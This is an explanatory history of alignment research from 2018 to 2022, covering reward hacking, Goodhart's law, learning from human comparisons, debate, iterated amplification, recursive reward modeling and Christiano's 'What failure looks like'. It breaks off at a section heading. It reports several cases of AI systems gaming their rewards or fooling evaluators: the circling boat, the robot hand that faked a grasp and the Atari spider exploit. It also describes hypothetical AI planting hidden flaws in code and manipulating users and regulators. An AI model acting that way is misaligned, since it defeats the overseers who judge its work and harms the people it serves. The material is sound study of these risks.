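# How Fears That AI Would Optimize Only What People Can Measure Shaped Alignment Research, 2018–2022

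## Background: rewards, proxies and human judgment before 2018

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Between 2018 and 2022, several alignment researchers argued that advanced AI might fail by scoring well on everything people can measure or judge while the things they care about were lost. This outcome can be called measurement-limited failure. Three pieces of work from those years are relevant to it. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, proposed recursive reward modeling in 2018. A 2021 proposal was to practice alignment on models that already outperform some people at some tasks. Starting in 2022, experimenters asked non-experts to get reliable answers from a model that knew more than they did. It is unclear whether the warnings led to this work, because much of the technical groundwork had been published by the end of 2017, before Paul Christiano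 published a well-known version of the warning in 2019.

The names Christiano, Jan Leike and Ajeya Cotra recur in this history. Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. He finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, then researched alignment at the AI company OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, according to the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021). Leike worked on learning from human feedback at DeepMind for four years and moved to OpenAI in early 2021, according to Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Cotra joined Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, as a Research Analyst in July 2016, according to its staff page *Ajeya Cotra*. In early 2021 she introduced herself on an online forum as a Senior Research Analyst there.

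### Reward functions and proxies

Much of the early work used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and acts, and a reward function gives what happened a numerical score. Training adjusts the agent to make its total score as large as possible. Anything the designers wanted but left out of the reward function has no effect on training.

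In an Atari game the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward has to be some function of the robot's sensors, but it is not clear which function. Designers then fall back on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, as a poor proxy that yields degenerate results when a program optimizes it directly.

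In 2016, OpenAI trained agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who described the episode in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) later explained the behavior by noting that designers often reward an agent for steps toward a goal, which makes learning easier but can change which behavior earns the most reward.

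Researchers call getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring "reward hacking". Here the flaw was easy to find because anyone watching the boat could see that it was racing badly. Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human evaluation might have kept the agent from going in circles.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy can work well for years and then fail once someone or something optimizes it hard. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) contrasts his formulation with the looser versions now in circulation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) applied the law to an imaginary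 office-cleaning robot. Under ordinary conditions the robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, so a designer might reward it for using bleach. The robot might then use more than it needs, or pour the bleach down the drain.

A small model shows why the amount of optimization pressure matters. Let G be the goal, M the proxy and ξ the error, so that M = G + ξ. Optimizing means picking options with a high M, which favors both high G and high ξ. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. An option with proxy value m then has an expected true value of m/2, so moving from M = 2 to M = 4 raises the expected G from 1 to 2. The gain in G is smaller than the gain in M, but pushing harder still helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this mild form with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.

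With other kinds of error, stronger optimization can make outcomes worse. If huge errors are more common than huge true values, the options with the most extreme proxy values will mostly be the ones with extreme errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the correlation between the proxy M and the goal G turns negative among the top values of M. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three regimes by how heavy the two tails are. Optimization stays useful while the goal has the heavier tail. As the error's tail grows heavier, optimization becomes useless and eventually harmful, so that expected G falls as selection tightens.

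A proxy can fail through selection, but acting on it can also break its link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's examples include a teacher who alters grades, which raises the measure without improving learning, and the (possibly legendary) residents of colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The bleach robot resembles the cobra breeders because someone else set the incentive and the robot satisfies it in a way the designer had not considered.

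Even so, a proxy need not fail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for one formal setting, that some proxy will improve on present performance if designers constrain the agent's capabilities enough. In the same setting, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. The danger therefore depends on how strong the optimizer is and on how the proxy errs in extreme cases, where designers have the least data.

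### Learning a reward from human comparisons

If hand-written rewards invite such errors, a person could judge the agent's behavior instead. The obstacle was cost. Agents of the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch and score. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way around this. Christiano led the research, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*, a profile from an AI evaluation organization that he later advised, and Leike was among the DeepMind co-authors. Their method is a loop:

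1. The agent acts, at first at random, and the software takes pairs of clips from its behavior, each one to two seconds long.
2. A person watches both clips and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. The person can also call them equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the software drops the pair.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score behavior the way the person would.
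4. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize the reward model's scores, and the agent's new behavior supplies the next clips.

Step 3 requires a rule for predicting choices from scores. The reward model scores each moment of a clip, and the software adds up the scores to get the two clips' totals, R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). Equal totals give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of three gives about 95 percent. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. They trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, although choosing pairs this way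 made the results worse on some tasks.

People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents given the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. The best-known result was a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip.

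The method exploits the fact that a backflip is easier to recognize than to specify. Leike and colleagues named the general approach reward modeling and described it as separating what to achieve, which the user teaches, from how to achieve it, which the agent works out. Because the user "only has to evaluate outcomes", a person can train an agent to do things that the person cannot do, provided that judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues assumed that judging is easier for many tasks, but noted that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question may be no easier than finding it. They expected checking to become the easier task again if the user also asks for an explanation. For tasks too complex for people to evaluate directly, they proposed recursive reward modeling, in which already trained agents help with the evaluation. Reward modeling later became the standard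 way to train language models on human judgments, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The reward model is still a proxy for the judgments of the evaluator, the person whose choices train it, and those judgments are themselves a proxy for the goal. Christiano and colleagues saw the first proxy fail in the game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long volleys. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in current systems. Early in training, high scores go with real quality, but strong optimization pushes the model toward outputs that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score. Fresh comparisons can correct this if the people making them can see what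 is wrong.

### Failures that satisfy the evaluator

In one 2017 experiment, people judged videos of a robot trying to grasp an object, but they could not tell from the videos whether it had succeeded. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on video even though the hand wasn't holding anything. The reward model had correctly learned that people approved of clips that looked like grasping, so more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

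Anyone watching the boat could see that its score was misleading, but the robot hand earned a high score because it fooled the people judging it. The evidence is thin, since it is a single example in a blog post that doesn't report how often such things happened. It also doesn't show that the agent intended to fool anyone, because trial and error will settle on whatever position people approve of. The problem was easy to fix, since people judge a grasp well once they can see depth, and the white lines made depth visible. OpenAI still drew the general conclusion that the algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. An evaluator reading a long technical argument on an unfamiliar subject may have no comparable aid.

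*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "outer alignment" for the question of whether the training objective matches what people want. The objective did not match in either the boat or the hand example. "Inner alignment" is the question of whether the trained model pursues that objective or a different one that happened to earn high scores during training.

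### Scalable oversight in 2016 and afterwards

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* included scalable oversight, called "scalable supervision" in the abstract, among its five research problems. Amodei and colleagues described a designer who knows the right objective, or can at least ask a person about it, but cannot do so often because human judgment takes too much time and effort. For the paper's example of a cleaning robot, the right objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designer relies on signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

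"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward only a small fraction of the time and has to learn which easily observed signals predict it, and under what conditions. The paper suggested a first experiment: reveal the reward in a random 10 percent of episodes and check whether the agent learns nearly as fast as when it sees the reward in every episode. The 2017 method of learning from human comparisons also addressed the scarcity of human feedback, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that it cut the amount of human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude.

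By 2022, "scalable oversight" referred to a harder problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. These included models that know things people don't and models that deliberately mislead people. More time may not help an evaluator who cannot tell a good result from a bad one. The newer meaning has since become common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines scalable oversight as the study of techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones, and does not mention cost.

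Papers often credit the newer meaning of "scalable oversight" to Amodei and colleagues (2016). Bowman and colleagues cite them for it, as does *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), while *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the two definitions separately. A citation of Amodei and colleagues therefore does not show that they had already posed the problem of tasks people cannot judge. They came close to it with one of their examples, a robot that hides a mess under the rug, which would please the user at first glance. But they expected the agent to avoid this because its real reward would come from a detailed human evaluation, and they assumed the evaluation would find the mess.

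## 2018: Recursive reward modeling and its sources

In 2018 Christiano published "An unaligned benchmark", an essay about the kind of AI system that safer designs would have to compete with. The system plans ahead using a learned model of the world, and people train its reward function by judging the observations that its plans would produce. Once the plans become too complicated to follow, people can judge only whether the results look good. Christiano expected a strong planner to find ways to make the sensors show good things whether or not they were happening. The robot hand of 2017 had learned such a trick by chance, in a setup with a single camera.

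Between May and November 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for training AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided: debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling. All three use AI to help with the judging.

### Iterated amplification and debate

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. They warned that designers often settle for a short-term proxy for such tasks. Their example was user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and tends to correlate with long-term benefit to society. An agent that maximizes it might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings, and at large scale this could lead to systemic crashes.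 Christiano described this kind of failure and a possible remedy in a technical paper five months before his better-known essay of March 2019.

The remedy, iterated amplification, starts from a question that a person cannot answer well alone, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. The person puts smaller questions to copies of the AI: which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost can split again into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person weighs the answers, which takes value judgments such as how much risk to accept, and the AI trains to give the resulting verdict directly. This avoids training the AI on people's quick judgments, which would teach it their mistakes, or on how real systems turn out, which would mean waiting about ten years for each data point. The person then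 works with copies of the improved AI, and their joint answers improve again. At first the AI answers at random and the person can settle only simple questions, but once the AI learns those, they become parts of harder ones. The copies need not work together efficiently, because the AI can learn from their joint answer even if ten copies do only slightly better than one.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, using a hand-written program in place of a person. In one problem, the AI gets a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and must say where an item ends up after the rule is applied dozens of times. To find an item's position after eight steps, the program asks for its position after four steps, then asks the same question from there. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice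 as much computation. They consulted the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per problem, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. They acknowledged that these tests left open whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

Debate sets two AIs against each other in front of a human judge. In an example from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to survey every destination, because a debater who knows of a better one, or of a hidden flaw, can win by naming it. Against a strong opponent, Alice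 therefore does best to open with the best destination. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They said only experiments could show whether it holds in a given setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" reported an experiment in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. When debaters chose the six pixels it saw, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them, so the experiment did not test whether a person can resist a persuasive falsehood. Experiments with human judges came later.

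### DeepMind's proposal

Leike and colleagues began their November 2018 paper by contrasting games with real tasks. Games suit research because a score or a winner makes progress easy to measure. Performance on real tasks, from answering emails to running a business, is "not easily measurable", because the objective exists only in the user's intentions. Christiano's essay started from the same problem, but Leike and colleagues treated it more practically. They presented the lack of reward functions first as an obstacle to using reinforcement learning outside games, and degenerate behavior as something any solution would have to avoid.

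They also wanted to leave agents free to surprise people. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game decided by move 37, which no human would have recommended. No human would have recommended the boat's laps of the lagoon either, but AlphaGo's move served the intended goal and the laps did not. Copying human behavior would rule out both, so an agent has to learn the goal itself. Leike and colleagues called the task of creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions the "agent alignment problem". They limited it to one agent and one user, and set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should serve.

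Their approach rests on two assumptions:

1. AI systems can learn user intentions accurately enough. Most people manage to learn what others want, and machine learning had already learned other fuzzy concepts, such as what makes a picture show a cat and not a dog, when it had enough labeled examples.
2. For many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior.

The first assumption matters because Leike and colleagues hoped that one learned reward could solve a whole class of problems, including agents that disable their off switches or cheat when nobody is watching. They gave a short proof that a suitable reward exists. Let H be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H. If H is not empty, any agent that maximizes this reward will behave as intended. The proof does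 not show that a reward model can represent such a function or learn it from a practical amount of feedback, and Leike and colleagues discussed both problems.

The second assumption helps only if the user can evaluate the agent's work. A person may be unable to judge a block of machine code, a folded protein, or a plan to release a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects come later. Recursive reward modeling is meant to reach such tasks. The user first trains an agent, A₁, by ordinary reward modeling, then uses its help to judge the work of a second agent, A₂, which is also trained by reward modeling. In general, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user train agent Aₖ. Aₖ₋₁ might summarize large amounts of data, solve part of the problem, or interpret Aₖ's internal workings. As the chain grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and relies more on agents that the user has reason to trust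 from earlier rounds.

### A worked example: the fantasy novel

Suppose a user wants an agent to write a fantasy novel. Under ordinary reward modeling, someone would have to read a whole novel to give a single piece of feedback. Leike and colleagues proposed training helper agents for separate parts of the evaluation. One summarizes the plot, another checks spelling and grammar, and others track character development and assess the flow of the prose. Each job is narrower than writing a novel and produces much less text, and most educated people could do it. The user trains the helpers by judging their reports, then uses the reports to judge each draft of the novel. Those judgments train the reward model for the agent that writes it.

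Some of the difficulty remains in evaluating the helpers, because someone has to read the book to tell whether a plot summary is faithful. The user could split this job too, for instance into chapter summaries that a person can check quickly, an approach OpenAI later tried in its work on summarizing books. Literary quality may be harder to divide this way, since a novel could earn good reports on plot, grammar, characters and flow and still be dull.

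Leike explained the general procedure in a Future of Life Institute interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (December 2019), using the design of a computer chip as an example. Even an expert could not take in the whole design, but a user can say which properties matter, such as how many operations the chip performs per second and how hot it runs. Evaluating each property becomes a subtask for a helper. If the user cannot judge a helper's report, the user splits that subtask too, until a person can directly judge every task at the bottom. Training then runs from the bottom up. Consulting the whole tree of people and helpers about everything the main agent does would take too long, so a single model learns to predict the tree's verdicts, and the main agent trains on those predictions as its reward.

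The chip is easier to evaluate than the novel because a laboratory could build it and measure its speed and temperature. The novel has no such test, so its evaluation ultimately depends on someone's opinion of a report.

### The analogy with alternating quantifiers

Leike and colleagues used an analogy from Irving and colleagues to argue that recursion could extend human supervision a long way. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent proposes a solution x and the user checks it. If φ(x) means "x passes the check", the agent's task is to show that ∃x φ(x), "there is an x that passes", by finding one. This resembles NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

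Adding a helper makes the claim more demanding, as Leike illustrated in the comments on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), a post announcing the paper on the online forum LessWrong. One agent, the planner, proposes a plan x. Another, the critic, proposes the plan's largest weakness y, and the user judges whether the plan holds up despite it. The planner is now trying to show that ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), "there is an x such that for all y, x holds up against y". The user doesn't have to check every possible weakness, because if the critic always finds the worst one, a plan that survives it would survive the others too. Each further level of recursion adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all".

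A counting problem from Irving and colleagues shows how much work this can save. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 173 prime numbers from 1 to 1,024, when there are 172. The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to count all the primes. Alice must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 173. At least one is therefore wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds, a single number remains, and the judge tests it. A range of about a million numbers would need only twenty rounds. Irving and colleagues proved that with enough rounds and perfect play, a judge restricted to quick checks can settle any problem in a large class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

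The theorem requires players who always find the best move and a judge who applies the test without error. Irving and colleagues described their complexity arguments as "analogies only", and Christiano wrote on the forum that the analogy is loose because training does not find the best action at each step. This gap matters when something optimizes against the critic. If the critic misses one fatal flaw in ten, training will favor plans with the kinds of flaws it misses. The analogy also depends on the user being able to evaluate φ. A dispute about whether a novel's prose is good may never come down to a fact the judge can check, as the dispute about primes does.

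Leike and colleagues supported their second assumption by citing the widespread belief that P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, is smaller than NP. If that belief is right, checking a solution is much easier than finding one for some problems, but those problems come with a precise test. Leike later added everyday examples in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, which he wrote at OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT. He cited sports fans who can follow a match and buyers who can compare smartphones. He also estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject.

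Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because committees reject most papers. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of submissions would agree on 62.5 percent of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right. Leike acknowledged that evaluating something is sometimes harder than producing it, as when detecting a forged signature is harder than writing one's own. He also thought that work made to deceive could be much harder to judge. A malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in training code by controlling only the code's random numbers, and a reviewer who didn't know about this trick would miss it.

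### Omitted criteria, compounding errors and five challenges

The recursive scheme requires the user to divide the evaluation into parts that together cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warned that if the user neglects one aspect, the new agent might optimize it "in an arbitrary (i.e. undesirable) direction". None of the helpers in the novel example checks for plagiarism, for instance, so an agent could satisfy them all by copying a good published book. The list of criteria is then a proxy for what the user wants, and the scheme can fail in the same way as the measures it replaces.

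Leike and colleagues hoped recursion could help here too, with one agent proposing how to divide the evaluation and another looking for omissions. They also suggested using later real-world results as feedback on the division. In the 2019 interview, Leike was more cautious and expected human experts to write the divisions by hand. He thought this could work for many tasks to a depth of perhaps three to five levels. He called having agents propose the divisions "very, very far future stuff".

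Errors might also build up along the chain. If each level preserved the intended verdict 95 percent of the time, and errors were independent and never canceled out, five levels would preserve it only 77 percent of the time. The real figure could be higher or lower, because agents might catch one another's mistakes or all share a blind spot. Leike and colleagues wrote that if the errors stay bounded and each step produces an aligned agent, one could argue, much as in a proof by induction, that the whole chain is aligned. They left open whether the errors stay bounded. A year later Leike told the Future of Life Institute that his team still hadn't done much work on the question.

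Even a single step of reward modeling faced five challenges, according to Leike and colleagues:

- Amount of feedback. People may not be able to supply enough judgments at a reasonable cost.
- Feedback distribution. A reward model can be wrong about situations unlike those it trained on, and a learning agent keeps reaching new situations.
- Reward hacking. The agent may exploit a flaw in the reward model, or interfere with the feedback, code or hardware that determines its reward.
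- Unacceptable outcomes. Some mistakes, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient, are too costly to learn from by making them.
- Reward-result gap. An agent may behave badly even with the right reward, for example because it explored too little to find the best behavior.

They suggested ten approaches to these challenges, including continuous feedback, deliberate searches for weaknesses in the reward model, and agents that ask for help when they are uncertain. They called exploitation of the reward model "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling" and had already demonstrated it in an experiment.

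### A frozen reward model in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine games without access to the score. The agents first imitated an expert player and then learned from comparisons of short clips, as in the 2017 work. In most runs, a program replaced the human evaluator and chose between clips according to the game's true reward. This reduced the human labor the experiments required and gave the researchers a reliable standard for checking what the reward model had learned. The method outperformed imitation alone in seven of the nine games and reached superhuman scores in two, Pong and Enduro.

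The researchers then took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent from scratch to maximize its scores. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a reward model that was still learning, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the reward predicted by the frozen model rose while the true score collapsed. Leike later described one such exploit in Hero, where players earn points by shooting spiders. The agent stood close to a spider and began to fire, then turned away so that the shot missed. The agent received reward for a hit that was apparently about to happen, and because the spider survived, it could do this repeatedly.

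Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When feedback continued, scores sometimes fell temporarily while predicted reward rose, but new comparisons corrected the problem. They concluded that a person who keeps giving feedback can prevent reward hacking in Atari games. However, the evaluator in most of their runs was a program that knew the true reward, so no agent could have deceived it as the robot hand deceived people.

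The runs with human evaluators suggest that their judgments can also be a source of error. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, agents trained on human comparisons did clearly worse than agents trained on the program's comparisons. The evaluators tended to favor clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, apparently to encourage it, but the reward model turned this preference into what Ibarz and colleagues called "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behavior. In Montezuma's Revenge, the evaluators also penalized the character's death, which doesn't lower the game's score.

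### Whether the idea came from Christiano

The LessWrong post announcing the paper called it a new research agenda. In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether it was "a subset of Paul's agenda", because Christiano had already written about applying reward modeling recursively. Wei Dai was glad that more people would work on Christiano's ideas, but disappointed that DeepMind did not seem to have a separate approach whose success or failure would be independent of them.

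Leike replied that he was not entirely sure. He wrote that when his group developed recursive reward modeling, they had understood amplification to be something quite different, in which an AI imitates an expert's reasoning step by step. In another commenter's example, such an AI might find 1+2+3+4 by asking for 1+2 and for 3+4 and then adding the results. In recursive reward modeling, Leike explained, one agent does the whole task, and the user divides only the job of judging it. But he added that "amplification" had come to cover so much, including debate and AlphaGo, that it was not obvious to him what it excluded.

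Christiano answered that iterated amplification was a very general framework for any training process that repeats two steps. The first makes an agent more capable, usually by letting several copies work together, and the second trains a new agent to match the result. Recursive reward modeling fit this description, but he believed DeepMind's researchers had "arrived at [it] mostly independently". He had meant the framework as a tool for analysis, not a claim to priority. He thought people would probably train AI this way even if they never read his work, and noted that two similar methods for learning board games had appeared at about the same time.

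Christiano's answer carries some weight because he was declining credit that a commenter had offered him. But he was reporting his understanding of other people's work, and "mostly" allows for some influence. The paper shows close contact between the two groups. Leike and colleagues cited both amplification and debate, described their own method as an instance of iterated amplification, and named Christiano first among those they thanked for detailed feedback. The only essay by Christiano alone in their reference list is a 2017 piece on directions for alignment research, not "An unaligned benchmark." The citations and acknowledgments suggest that DeepMind's proposal grew out of shared technical work and conversation, but they do not show that it was a response to a particular story about how AI might fail.

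Wei Dai also objected that people judge reliably only within a limited range of circumstances, and that a very capable AI might change the user's surroundings until the user's judgments were no longer reliable. An agent could then satisfy its user perfectly and still do harm. Leike called this "an obviously important problem" but said it was outside the scope of the paper, which aimed to align one agent with one user. Wei Dai answered that the two problems are not fully separate, since it is hard to define alignment with a user without saying which of the user's judgments should count.

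In the 2019 interview, Leike explained what had led him to this work. He became interested in the safety of highly general AI around 2012 and wrote a PhD on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that nobody could build. When deep reinforcement learning began to succeed, he turned to experiments because theory was of little use for understanding the new systems. He looked for methods that would work with deep learning and continue to work as AI became more capable than people. He also expected people to build agents that act in the world, as well as systems that answer questions. He said reward modeling was needed because the real world has no built-in reward functions, and he again compared the boat with AlphaGo's 37th move. Leike didn't mention Christiano's essay "What failure looks like", which was then nine months old. That omission is weak evidence, since the interviewer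 asked mainly about technical work, but the reasons he gave are enough to explain the paper without the essay.

### Recursive reward modeling after 2018

In the same interview, Leike said that the recursive part of the proposal was still "basically only in the idea stage". Testing it required tasks that were too hard for people to judge directly but easy enough for the AI of the time, and few tasks met both conditions. Researchers could create one artificially by asking someone who barely knows chess to recognize checkmate, with a helper that colors the threatened squares, but Leike thought this would teach them little that simpler experiments on noisy feedback couldn't. He also doubted that the method would suit moral philosophy, because he knew of no firm facts on which to base the lowest level of judgments.

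At OpenAI, Leike still supported recursive reward modeling but expected less of it. He wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that it "won't scale indefinitely", but it would only have to scale far enough to supervise AI systems doing alignment research, which could then take on the harder problems. An OpenAI experiment in which AI-written critiques helped people find 50 percent more flaws had made him much more optimistic about the method. The experiment tested the method's basic component, AI help with a human judgment, on a task that was not hard for people, but it did not test a chain of agents in which each helps to train the next.

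By 2026 the term "recursive reward modeling" appeared mostly in lists of possible approaches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it one line, "Use AI to help humans evaluate AI". *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* groups it with iterated amplification as a way to divide hard evaluations into simpler ones. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a hierarchy of reward models that supervise one another, although in the 2018 proposal agents helped a person at each stage. The survey says the evidence for debate is mainly theoretical and the evidence for rewarding individual reasoning steps comes mostly from mathematics and programming. It cites no evidence on how well recursive reward modeling works, and concludes that it is too early to rank the three methods for agents in real use.

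## From 2019: "What failure looks like" and the objections to it

On March 17, 2019, four months after DeepMind's paper, Christiano published *What failure looks like* on LessWrong. It describes what might happen if people deploy powerful AI widely without solving intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what people want. Christiano thought the usual picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong. Part I, "You get what you measure", is about measurement-limited failure. He noted that none of his concerns were new, and he had raised some of them in the amplification paper.

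### The argument of Part I

Suppose someone wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice. They can try different messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behavior and search for actions that would win his vote. Either way, they soon find out whether they succeeded. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because that depends on what kind of society her election would help create, and no quick result shows whether he judged it well. Trial and error works for goals that people can measure over short periods. For other goals, Christiano argued, people need to understand what they are doing and why it will turn out well. He gave five pairs of examples:

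| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping someone live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

People already find the goals on the left easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the gap because it can try far more strategies than a person could and keep those that score well. Companies and governments would use it to pursue proxies for what they care about, and over time improving the proxies would stop serving those goals. A corporation that maximizes profit would start by giving customers things they value, but would end up mostly manipulating them, capturing regulators, and committing extortion and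 theft. Lawmakers would pass bills optimized to look helpful, and eventually the easiest way to look helpful would be to make real problems harder for voters to see. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisors would only make them believe they had had an effect.

People would notice some of this and improve the proxies or ban particular kinds of manipulation. Christiano expected such repairs to work for a while. But as the world grew more complex, people would no longer be able to work out by reasoning which repairs were good. They would have to choose repairs by trial and error too, and judge them by some further measure.

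In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while. Many sense that something is wrong, but reform movements don't know what to aim for, and any state that slows down falls behind its rivals. Educated people disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

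### Reported crime and actual crime

An invented example shows why a system scored on crime reports might hide crime rather than prevent it. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and residents report half of them, so the police receive 500 reports. One program prevents 10 percent of crimes, leaving 900, of which residents report 450. Another program prevents none but makes reporting so tedious that residents report only 40 percent of crimes, or 400. The system would choose the second program, although it leaves the city with 100 more crimes than the first. The first program would have to prevent 20 percent of crimes to get the same score.

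Now suppose the city notices and starts scoring the system on a survey in which residents mention 80 percent of crimes. Prevention gives a count of 720 and tedious forms give 800, so the system switches to prevention. But if another program made residents warier of the survey, so that they mentioned only 70 percent of crimes, the count would be 700 and the system would choose that program instead. The city could stop this only if someone understood why the count fell.

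*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) describes a similar case that didn't involve AI. Some US police departments track crime and police activity with a system called CompStat, and the results affect officers' pay and promotion. This led to widespread underreporting and misreporting of crime. In one year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80 percent, while officers said in interviews that crime had actually fallen about 40 percent. If both figures are right, the share of crime being recorded had fallen to a third of its earlier level. The evidence is weak, since Clarke took it from a podcast and the 40 percent figure rests on officers' impressions. People also eventually discovered the manipulation, which supports critics who expect such problems to be caught.

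### Influence-seeking systems and the Vox article

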